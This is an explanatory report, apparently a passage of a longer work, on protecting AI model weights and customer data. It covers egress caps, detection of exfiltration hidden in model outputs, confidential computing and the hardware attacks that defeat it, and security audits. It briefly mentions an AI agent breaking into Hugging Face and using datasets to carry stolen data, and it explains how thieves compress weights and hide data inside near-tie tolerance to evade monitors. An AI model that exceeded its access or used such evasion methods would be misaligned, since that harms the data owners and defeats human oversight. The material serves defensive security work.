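A limit on outgoing traffic, or egress, caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It has to be enforced by network equipment that an intruder on those machines doesn't control.

Such a cap is practical because a language model's normal output is tiny compared with its weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user generates ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A server with 10,000 such users sends out 0.3 GB a day. If the operator sets the cap at twice that amount, a thief has 0.3 GB a day to spare, and the 140 GB model takes

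140 / 0.3 ≈ 467 days.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed limits of this kind in 2024. He also suggested compressing the model's answers before sending them so that the operator can set an even lower cap.

The cap needs some headroom because demand varies by the hour. Operators can set an alarm for a server that keeps sending at its limit when few customers are online, or that sends more data than its answers account for. Brown and colleagues warn that large fluctuations in the load on AI servers could hide a theft. Sending images, audio and video also requires a much higher cap. They estimate that a user who receives an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video a day in addition to text needs about 38,500 times as much data as one who only reads text. They suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that send finished media to users, so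 that the cap on the machines holding the weights can stay low.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems. For this work, the company also had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why.

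In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls, saying they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It repeated the list in its April report on the Mythos Preview model. Neither list gives a figure for the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. According to both reports, the controls aren't meant to stop the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

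Egress limits were still on Anthropic's list of ten controls in August, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without showing which six. An egress limit protects only the sites that enforce it, and Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity at providers with uneven security.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This restricts where data can go, unlike a bandwidth cap, which limits how fast it can leave. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework also recommends restricting outgoing traffic from the environments where models run, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

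### How compression shortens a theft

A thief can shorten the transfer by making the file smaller. Brown and colleagues examined how much this helps an intruder who controls a model server and can read its unencrypted weights, but can't physically remove a drive. In their scenario, the server's connection is only as fast as customers need, and the defender inspects outgoing traffic for anything that doesn't look like a model's answer. The intruder hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers sent to fake customer accounts.

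Operators compress weights too, but their compressed model has to run efficiently and answer well as it is. A thief's copy doesn't have to run until after it has arrived, when the thief can expand it and repair the damage from compression with further training. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. In the paper's main experiment, the repair took 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original.

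That experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model whose weights normally take 16 bits each. At 1.15 bits per weight, the repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. When a leading ordinary compression method shrank the model to that size, it scored no better than guessing. At 0.58 bits per weight, the repaired model's score fell to 48.4%.

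A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, with its score dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although its repair used only 50 million tokens. These results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that models can be compressed 16 to 100 times with minimal loss. The researchers based their most striking figure, 160 times for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't test that model's answers. By the same measure, larger models seemed easier to compress. If that also holds for the quality of their answers, file size would give the most valuable models less protection against theft.

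To estimate the effect on a theft, Brown and colleagues use

days = (model size × compression ratio) / (output per account per day × accounts × hidden share),

with sizes in bits. They assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights, shrunk to 1/32 of its size, and at most 200,000 fake accounts with a tenth of each answer carrying stolen data. At those upper limits, a service that sends only text would leak the whole model in 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days compressed. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days uncompressed and less than four compressed.

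If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size raises the thief's chance of finishing the text-only theft unnoticed from about 0.2% to 83%. This calculation assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however active the thief is, though the paper acknowledges that heavier activity might be easier to notice. A ratio of 1/32 also leaves half a bit per weight, which is slightly stronger compression than the setting at which the small model lost eight points.

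An operator should set the bandwidth cap according to the model's compressed size. If a thief can shrink a 140 GB model to one bit per weight, the transfer at 10 Mbit/s takes about two hours instead of 31, and the operator would need a cap 16 times lower to make it take 31 hours again.

The paper also tests three changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the attacker's cost by only 3 to 10%. The second change regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. An attacker could largely undo this for a single layer with little effort, but recovering a whole model at once was much harder.

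The researchers consider a forensic watermark the most promising option. The owner makes tiny changes to some of the weights to encode where and when a copy was made. Embedding the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and the mark remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is far less training than a compressed model needs for repair, and the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark can help an owner trace a leak only after the stolen weights have been found.

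### Checking answers for hidden data

An operator can't block all outgoing traffic, because the server has to answer its customers, but it can check whether the answers are the ones the model should have given. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses a random number to choose among them. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that makes the choices repeatable. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of those choices.

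*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes logging every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then repeats a random sample of the requests and compares the results. The results can differ even when nobody has tampered with the answers, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. In the paper's experiments, these differences left the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions, so the check has to tolerate them.

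A thief can hide data within that tolerance, but only so much. If the check would accept k different tokens at some position, the choice between them can carry at most

log₂ k bits.

If only one token is acceptable at a position in the output, that position can carry no hidden data; if two are acceptable, it can carry one bit. Adding up all positions gives an upper limit for any method of hiding data, including methods nobody has thought of. This limit was measured on four open models with 500 prompts from real chats. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information a thief could extract to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, which would make theft more than 200 times slower. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a large difference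 for a service that produces billions of tokens.

The check should take little computing power. The trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass, which uses the hardware roughly three to five times more efficiently than generating it token by token. It also needs to check only a small sample of messages. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in 2 KB messages sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them contained hidden data, checking one message in 5,000 would cover about 1,000 of those every day.

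The operator also has to run and protect the second server. The check fails if the intruder controls that server, can alter the logs or can predict which messages it will examine. Rinberg and colleagues stress that the check isn't enough by itself, since it detects theft through the model's answers but not through other routes, such as an upload from a developer's laptop.

The earlier method also doesn't specify when suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token the method classes as dangerous. On four open models, this rule gave a false alarm in at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seeds.

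Their replacement accumulates evidence over many answers. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the system multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch too large to be a near-tie, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain such a mismatch, and λ, which is never negative, sets how strongly the system reacts. The system runs seven versions of this test, each with its own threshold for a large mismatch, and averages them. Harmless traffic doesn't increase the evidence on average, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 1 in 200 for the chance that q is wrong, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring runs.

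This rule caught every attack by intruders who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms in the tests. Intruders who knew the seeds could restrict their changes to near-ties, and some escaped detection. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rule missed all the intruders who knew the seeds within 250 answers, even when they leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking the 140 GB model would take about 37 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets.

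### Why these defences protect less on a shared platform

Anthropic has no reason to let customers download Claude's weights, so any large transfer out of its clusters is suspicious. But on a platform like Fireworks, customers routinely download their own models. A thief with a customer's key can request the same signed download link, and because the file comes from cloud storage, limiting the GPU machines' outbound bandwidth doesn't slow the theft. If the platform slowed all downloads to 10 Mbit/s, honest customers would also wait 31 hours for a 140 GB model.

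The insurer's adapter is too small for a cap to matter much. Copying it out over the same slow connection would take seven minutes, and even at the spare 0.3 GB a day in the earlier example, it would take less than two days. The claims letters and stored keys are smaller still.

Checking answers is also harder on a shared platform. It requires a record of prompts and answers, which conflicts with zero data retention unless the platform checks its sample before deleting it. The limit on false alarms holds only while the mix of prompts, the model and the serving software remain the same as during calibration. A platform with thousands of adapters might have to calibrate the check for many of them, and it would need to keep another copy of each adapter on the trusted server.

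Rules about who may download a file, and from where, protect small files better than limits on volume do. The insurer rarely needs to download its adapter, so the platform could block downloads until a second employee approves them, as Anthropic requires for access to its own weights. It could also reject requests from outside the insurer's network, even with a valid key. These rules don't stop an intruder who can change them through the control plane.

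Blocking outgoing traffic by default can stop small files too, but customers' jobs still need access to some sites. If one of those sites accepts uploads from anyone, a thief can send stolen data there, much as the agent in July used Hugging Face datasets to carry its stolen material.

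## Protecting weights and data on machines someone else runs

With ordinary encryption, someone who steals a disk or taps a cable can't read the data, but an intruder with working credentials can. Fireworks AI encrypts its customers' data in storage and in transit, yet intruders with such credentials reached datasets and unfinished models there in October 2026.

### What ordinary encryption leaves open

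When the insurer uploads its claims letters, the storage system encrypts them before writing them to disk, so someone who steals the disk can't read the letters. TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, similarly protects data while it crosses a network.

The storage system has to decrypt the letters whenever an authorised program requests them. It recognises authorised programs by their credentials, so a thief with the same credentials also receives the decrypted letters.

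A GPU can't run the model on encrypted weights, so the server decrypts them when it loads them, and they stay readable in memory for as long as the service runs. Prompts are also readable while the model is answering them. An intruder with administrator rights on the server, or an employee of the cloud company that owns it, could copy the weights and prompts from memory without opening the encrypted files.

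### Keys held by the customer

A platform normally keeps the encryption keys as well as the encrypted files. Fireworks also lets customers hold the key to their datasets. Such arrangements generally use two layers of keys. The platform encrypts each file with a separate data key. A key service in the customer's cloud account then encrypts the data key with a master key, and the platform stores the encrypted data key next to the file. To read the file, the platform sends the encrypted data key to the customer's key service, which decrypts it and sends it back, so the master key never leaves the customer's account.

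If the insurer hears of a break-in, it can withdraw the platform's permission to use the master key. Once any data keys still in the platform's memory expire, nobody there can open the stored letters, not even an intruder with full control of the platform. Destroying the master key also makes encrypted backups unreadable, including ones the insurer doesn't know about. The key service can also log every request, so the insurer could notice unusual activity without waiting for the platform's investigation.

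An intruder with the platform's credentials can have the key service decrypt files, just as the platform does, until the insurer revokes the key. Revocation doesn't protect letters the intruder has already read. Attackers read Uber's licence data two days before Fireworks warned the company, so revoking a key in response to the warning would have been too late. Revocation also stops the insurer's own jobs from reading the files, and it has no effect on an adapter already in GPU memory.

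### How confidential computing works

A stricter key service would also check which software will use the key and on what kind of machine. Confidential computing makes this possible. It runs programs in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator isn't meant to be able to read. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system of this kind with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. If the insurer used one for its adapter, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

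1. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never receive. The GPU starts in its own confidential mode, and the link between processor and GPU carries encrypted data.
2. The processor takes a measurement, which is a digital fingerprint of the software loaded at launch, and signs it with a key that can be traced to the chipmaker. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own. This process is called attestation.
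3. The insurer's key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the insurer approved.
4. If they match, the key service sends the adapter's decryption key in a form that only the protected machine can open.
5. The software decrypts the adapter inside the protected memory and loads it onto the GPU. Prompts arrive encrypted, and answers leave encrypted.

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. If the approved program writes every prompt to a log, it will do so on a protected machine too. The insurer has to inspect the program or rely on someone who has, and approve a new fingerprint after every update. A dataset loader like the one that let an AI agent into Hugging Face would still run an attacker's code inside the protected memory. The hardware also doesn't stop a thief who has the insurer's API key from sending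 prompts like any other user.

Accounts disagree about how Nvidia protects the GPU's own memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, say that the H100 leaves this memory unprotected and that its successor, which they couldn't test, encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid also describe the newer GPUs' memory as encrypted. But Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, and Jain and colleagues say that the hardware only controls who may read the memory and doesn't encrypt it. If so, someone who bypassed that control with a hardware probe could read the weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, finds that Nvidia's closed design makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the protection works.

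Large models also need several GPUs. On the H100, traffic on the fast links between GPUs is unprotected, while the newer Blackwell generation can encrypt it. However, Yin and Wang found that a customer on one of these newer machines can't verify the software that sets up the switches between the GPUs, or the routes it has programmed. The customer has to trust the host for both.

Gekker and colleagues report that work on confidential computing has so far focused on running finished models. Training needs equal protection because it involves both the insurer's letters and the unfinished adapter. They also list practical obstacles, including the difficulty of investigating an incident when the operator can't look inside the protected memory.

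### How much it slows a model down

The protection hardly slows the GPU's calculations. Yin and Wang found that a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays come from communication between the processor and the GPU, which must pass through encrypted channels.

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the delay to the commands that start each calculation. On a B200, a command took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on and 3.45 without it. A model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which adds

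185 × (15.7 − 3.45) µs ≈ 2,270 µs,

or about 2.3 milliseconds. The measured step grew by almost exactly that much, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this cost by recording a whole step in advance and submitting it as one command. In a simplified test, doing so reduced the time for a protected step from 2.41 times the normal time to 1.04 times.

The losses in the table vary widely. The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, and the B300 figures come from Yin and Wang. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each token.

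| Workload | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model on one GPU, standard software | B200 | 34–39% |
| Ordinary model on one GPU, adapted software | B200 | Under 1% in most tests |
| Mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs | B200 | 1.5% |
| Mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | B200 | About 3% |
| Same eight-GPU system, short answers | B200 | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |
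| Ordinary model on one GPU, standard software | B300 | 13–22% |
| Mixture-of-experts model on one GPU, standard software | B300 | 25–28% |

Yin and Wang recovered much of the lost throughput by switching off a feature meant to overlap data transfers with other work. The protected channel can't overlap transfers, so leaving the feature on only wastes time. Switching it off raised one model's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, about 1% below an unprotected server with the feature also off. But an unprotected server would normally run with the feature on and reach 4,522, so the customer still loses about 9% of throughput.

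Loading a model can also take much longer. A model with 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds to load on the protected B300 with the default software. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by copying the data through several secure channels prepared in advance.

A service that loses a fraction s of its throughput needs

1 / (1 − s)

times as many GPUs for the same work. A loss of 3% therefore requires about 3% more GPUs, while a loss of 25% requires a third more. The insurer's reserved GPU, which is busy for six hours a day, could absorb either loss without a second machine. A platform that keeps its GPUs fully occupied could not.

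Both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business and have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable. Most of Yin and Wang's results come from single runs, and Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

### TEE.fail and Battering RAM

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers defeated the memory protection on Intel and AMD processors with cheap equipment. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

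Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer costing less than 50 euros. The interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack works on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type, and leaves no trace. It requires access to the motherboard, which KU Leuven suggests maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme might have.

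*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on DDR5, the newer type of memory, using an interposer that only reads memory traffic. The interposer cost under $1,000 to build, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack exploits the way these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An eavesdropper can compile a dictionary of these values and recognise them when they appear again.

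The attacker also has to modify the server's operating system so that the target data passes through the memory module with the interposer. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully trusted and up to date.

With that key, an attacker can sign false measurements for other machines. The researchers also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed the check while running GPU jobs without protection. The insurer's key service would accept the false signatures as valid and send the adapter's key to an unprotected machine. The attacker could use a key from any suitable server, without access to the one the insurer normally uses, if they could also redirect the insurer's job to a machine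 of their choice.

Intel (2025) said in response to the Battering RAM attack that its memory encryption was never designed to withstand attackers with this kind of physical access. It did not plan to register the attack as a vulnerability, but said an integrity-checking mode on its newer processors can provide additional protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no countermeasures. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how current processors encrypt memory.

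Customers can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from specific processors they know are in a secure building. Intel notes that the owners of machines can prove which ones they control. This restriction helps against false attestations from elsewhere, but the customer still has to trust the people who can enter the building. Confidential computing was supposed to remove the need to trust the cloud company, but the chipmakers' replies show that customers must still rely on its physical security.

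The technology still helps against intruders who break in over the internet and gain administrator rights on the host. The intruders at Fireworks and Hugging Face worked remotely, and nobody has reported that they had physical access to a server. Physical attacks are a greater concern for a company with a closed model that a foreign state wants, since the state may be able to recruit a technician.

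### CloakLM

CloakLM (Jain and colleagues, June 2026) is software that makes weights harder to reassemble after someone has copied them from a GPU's memory. AI software normally places weights in long, continuous stretches of memory and loads the model's layers in order. This regularity helps a thief work out which numbers belong together.

CloakLM disrupts the pattern by loading the layers in random order and scattering the weights across memory in 2 MB pages. It keeps a map of their locations so that the model can still use them. It also fills the connection between processor and GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it.

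Jain and colleagues tested it on Nvidia L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, they could reassemble up to 11 GB of weights from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in the same time. That amount fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

different orders. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. It also added about 9 seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 35 seconds to that of the largest. Once the models were running, the researchers measured no slowdown as long as CloakLM rearranged the memory only occasionally.

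The attack, which taps the connection to the GPU, was only simulated, because a real test needs special hardware. In the simulation, an attacker could copy a small two-class classifier perfectly when it was unprotected. Shuffling the layers reduced the copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

CloakLM assumes that the host's software, including the operating system and drivers, is trustworthy. An intruder who controls the host can read the map and put the weights back in order. Confidential computing is designed to protect against such an intruder, so the two methods cover different attacks and a platform could use both.

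A thief might also work out where the scattered pages belong by comparing them with a public model. The attacker in the main test knew the model's design and one correct answer but didn't try this. If a company has retrained an open model only slightly, each page may still resemble the original closely enough to reveal its place. Scattering the weights also doesn't hide prompts or passwords, which are often short enough to fit on a single page.

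### Sealed modules for weights

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a secure weight module, a device that would store a model's weights and do all the calculations with them inside a tamper-resistant case. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, but this one would need the power of a full GPU instead of a fairly simple chip.

The module would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as a request to run the model on a prompt. The weights would sit in write-once storage, with no way to leave the device. Sensors would detect attempts to open the case so that the module could erase its contents. With so few components, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the weights can't get out, which is probably impossible for an ordinary GPU.

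Nobody has built such a module. Gekker and colleagues think a complete one is likely to be several years away, and cite estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance against the most capable states. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%, but this can't be measured until a device exists.

Even with a perfect module, a customer could still train an imitation on the model's answers. The module also can't protect copies of the weights elsewhere, such as old checkpoints, and the insurer's letters and stored keys would remain outside it. The module seems better suited to a company with one very valuable model than to a platform like Fireworks, where customers constantly add and replace adapters.

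### Making stolen keys less useful

Most of the known losses at Fireworks' customers involved stored data and keys, so better memory protection would probably not have prevented them. Cheaper measures can limit what a thief gains from stolen data or keys.

The insurer's claims program only has to send prompts to one model. If its key permits nothing else, a thief who steals it can run up a bill but can't download the adapter or the letters, and a spending limit caps the bill. Giving each program a separate key also lets the insurer cancel one without interrupting the others. Fireworks passes all of a customer's stored secrets to every evaluator, so the only keys the insurer should store on Fireworks are ones with little access and low spending limits. A thief can still do whatever a stolen key allows, and even read-only access can be enough, as it was with the key that Cursor gave Fireworks.

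Network restrictions make a key work only from approved addresses. They stop a thief who copies the key and uses it from outside the approved network, but not an intruder inside it. They are also awkward to set up for a platform that runs on many cloud providers, because the list of approved addresses becomes long and keeps changing.

Short lifetimes reduce the value of keys that turn up in old files. If a key is valid for a period T and a theft is equally likely at any point in that period, the thief has on average

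T / 2

left to use it. For a key that lasts a year, this is six months, and for one that lasts an hour, 30 minutes. The credentials in Cursor's traces, most of them from 2025, would have been useless in the autumn of 2026 if they had expired after a day. But half an hour is plenty for an automated attack, and an intruder who can issue new keys doesn't depend on the old ones.

Companies can also remove secrets from agent traces before storing them. Filters search for known formats, such as the fixed prefixes of many API keys, and for long random-looking strings. They easily miss an ordinary password in the middle of a sentence. A filter that catches 99% of 10,000 secrets leaves 100 in storage, and the attacker at Cursor needed only a few. Keeping secrets away from the agent is safer. A separate program can hold the key and add it to the agent's requests on their way out, so the key never appears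 in the trace.

Deletion limits how much there is to steal. A company that stores d records a day and deletes each after L days has

d × L

records at any time. If the insurer stored 100 letters a day and kept them for 30 days, a thief would find 3,000. After three years without deletion, there would be more than 109,000. The insurer also has to find out whether the platform's backups follow the same schedule.

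### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention, the platform discards a prompt and its answer once the model has replied. Someone who breaks in later can't find them, but an intruder already inside can still read them as they pass through.

The promise usually applies to particular functions, and any function that needs the data later has to store it. A batch job's requests wait in a file until the platform has free capacity, and the results wait until the customer collects them. A training job may read the same dataset several times. Evaluations reuse test questions so that the customer can compare scores, and they need the grader's key on every run. A platform can therefore keep its promise for ordinary prompts and still hold a lot of customer data, like the datasets and secrets that intruders reached at Fireworks.

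Customers normally can't verify that a platform discards their prompts, and the security company Dragos found signs that some AI services had ignored the setting to do so. Attestation could help if independent experts examined the platform's software and confirmed that it never saves prompts. The signed measurement would then show customers that their requests were going to the version the experts examined, as long as attackers couldn't forge the measurement.

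### Which measure stops which attack

| Measure | Attacks it stops or limits | Attacks it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage and in transit | Theft of disks, tapping of network cables | Use of valid credentials, reading of memory |
| Encryption key held by the customer | Reading of stored files after the customer revokes the key | Misuse before then, use of copies already decrypted |
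| Confidential computing | Reading of memory by remote intruders with control of the host | Use of stolen API keys, flaws in the protected software, physical attacks such as TEE.fail |
| CloakLM | Reassembly of weights from raw copies of GPU memory | Attacks by anyone who controls the host, theft of prompts and keys |
| Secure weight module (not yet built) | Copying of weights from the server, including by physical tampering | Imitation through answers, theft of copies kept elsewhere |
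| Narrow permissions and spending limits | Use of a stolen key for other tasks, very large bills | Misuse within the permitted task |
| Network restrictions | Use of a stolen key from an unapproved address | Attacks from inside the approved network |
| Short key lifetimes | Use of keys found in old files | Immediate use, creation of new keys by an intruder |
| Removing secrets from traces | Use of stolen traces to enter other systems | Use of secrets the filter missed, theft of the remaining text |
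| Deletion | Theft of data no longer needed | Use of copies already stolen, theft of current data |
| Zero data retention | Later theft of prompts and answers | Interception during processing, theft of datasets, batch files and evaluation secrets |

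## What security certificates and security levels show

The insurer can't check who at Fireworks AI can open its letters, or whether old keys expire. Platforms therefore pay outside auditors to examine such things and show customers the result, usually a SOC 2 report or a certificate under the standards ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. These documents cover how a company manages its security or its AI work, but not what kind of attacker it could keep out. The research organisation RAND has a scale of security levels to rate that.

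### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, the rules and technical measures that protect its customers' data. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, sets the standards, and only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign the report. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is not a certification. She compares it to the audit of a company's accounts, which gives the same level of assurance, and says a badge would wrongly imply that all examined companies had done the same things.

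A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three and twelve months. Suppose a platform has a rule that employees lose access on the day they leave. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and that somebody is responsible for it. For a Type II report, the auditor also takes a sample of people who left during the period and checks whether each lost access on the day they left.

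Such tests rely on samples. If a control fails in a fraction f of cases and the auditor examines n of them, the chance of seeing no failure is roughly

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 2% of items fail a check, an auditor who samples 25 of them has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of finding no failures. If one key in 1,000 has far too much access, a random sample of 25 keys will miss it 97.5% of the time. The agent that broke into Hugging Face gained most of its access through one such credential.

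The company also chooses which of SOC 2's five sets of criteria (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy) the examination covers. It can cover one of them or all five, so two platforms with the same badge may have had quite different examinations. The public usually sees only the badge, and a customer who wants to know what was examined has to read the report. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that the report is restricted to parties who know enough about the system to understand it.

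### ISO certificates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards but certifies nobody. Separate certification bodies do that, and national accreditation bodies supervise them.

ISO 27001 requires a company to run an information security management system. The company has to identify its risks, choose controls, check whether they work and correct what doesn't. The current edition lists 93 possible controls, and a company may leave some out if it gives reasons. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. ISO 42001 applies the same method to AI, and Fireworks AI describes the standard's subject as responsible development, including risk assessment, transparency and the reduction of bias. This makes it less relevant to theft than ISO 27001.

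| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A licensed CPA | A certification body | A certification body |
| Against what | The AICPA's criteria on up to five subjects | Requirements for managing information security | Requirements for managing AI responsibly |
| Who draws the scope | The company, in its description of the system | The company, and the certificate states it | The company, and the certificate states it |
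| Weights and training data | Not named; covered if they belong to the described system | Not named; covered if the company lists them among its assets | Data for AI systems has its own controls, mainly on origin, quality and preparation |

None of the three specifies how hard it must be to copy a checkpoint. The company decides how much risk to accept, within limits the auditor finds reasonable, and the auditor checks whether the company made that decision properly and acted on it.

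Certifiers acknowledge these limits. EY CertifyPoint (2024) certified the management system behind Google's Firebase under ISO 27001, but the certificate states that it gives no "form of assurance on the performance of the organization", and cites the limitations of working from samples. Codeway's leak of chat messages from Firebase does not contradict the certificate, which covers Google's management, because the mistake was in Codeway's settings.

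### What the scope can leave out

Security audits most often leave out the controls of a platform's suppliers. In a SOC 2 report, a company can include a supplier's controls in the examination or carve them out. If it carves them out, the report names the supplier's service and the kinds of controls the supplier should have, but the auditor doesn't test them. Customers are then supposed to get the supplier's own report.

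Checking a platform that rents its machines can mean reading many reports. If Fireworks AI's report carved out all eight cloud providers the company used in mid-2025, the insurer would need up to nine reports to cover every machine its adapter might run on. Modular, another AI platform, offers a SOC 2 Type 2 report for 2025. The front page of its *Trust Center* lists suppliers including one company for its control plane, one for GPU resources and Amazon for cloud infrastructure, but a reader would have to check the report itself to learn whether the auditor tested any of them.

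Development networks can also fall outside an audit's scope. A company usually describes the service it sells, and an auditor can give a clean opinion on that service without examining the machines where engineers try out new software. In the second Fireworks break-in, Greig reported, the intruder reached development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. If Fireworks' SOC 2 report excluded both the machines and the provider, its auditor may have had no reason to examine anything the intruder used.

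The scope is also limited in time, so a Type II report whose period ended in June contains no tests from October. Every report is written on the assumption that customers do certain things themselves, such as removing former employees from their accounts.

The insurer would learn more from asking a few specific questions than from the badge. It could ask whether the system description covers the stores that hold adapters, checkpoints and evaluation secrets, and which suppliers the auditor left out. It could also ask whether the examination covered confidentiality as well as security, and which tests found exceptions.

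### The certificates Fireworks AI held

Fireworks' documentation from before the October break-ins lists a SOC 2 Type II report and certificates for ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and ISO 27701, which extends ISO 27001 to personal data. The three ISO certificates are more recent than the SOC 2 report, since an older version of the page listed them as "in progress". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the same four on Fireworks' page in its software marketplace, but this is weak confirmation because another company compiled that information from Fireworks' own trust centre.

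The "Scope" column of a table in the documentation gives the subject of each standard, such as information security management, but doesn't identify which parts of Fireworks each certificate covers. Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Achieves Triple ISO Certification* lists customers' datasets and fine-tuned models under the heading "What We Protect", but this is the company's account of its aims. A customer would need to read the certificates, which Fireworks offers for download in its Trust Center, to know whether they cover the systems that hold those files.

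It is also unclear who signed Fireworks AI's SOC 2 report. In its announcement, the company thanked Vanta, which sells software for preparing audits, and Advantage Partners for guiding it through the process. Guiding a company is a separate job from examining it, and the announcement doesn't identify the examiner.

News coverage since the break-ins doesn't mention any certifier or auditor suspending, withdrawing or revising any of the four. Certifiers can investigate without announcing it, so the lack of news doesn't mean that they have all reviewed the case and found nothing wrong.

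The breach does not prove that Fireworks failed its audits or should have failed them. The controls may have worked in every case the auditors sampled, and the intruder may have used systems outside the audits' scope. But Fireworks withdrew excessive permissions after the breach, which gives some reason for doubt because access rights are a central subject of both SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The next SOC 2 report could be more informative, because the AICPA's rules require a company to describe incidents in which it significantly failed to meet its commitments to customers. A report covering October 2026 should therefore mention the break-ins if the affected systems are in scope.

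### The allegations against Delve

An auditor's report is useful only if an auditor has done the work. In March 2026 an anonymous employee at a customer of Delve, an American start-up that sells software for preparing audits, accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions in advance.

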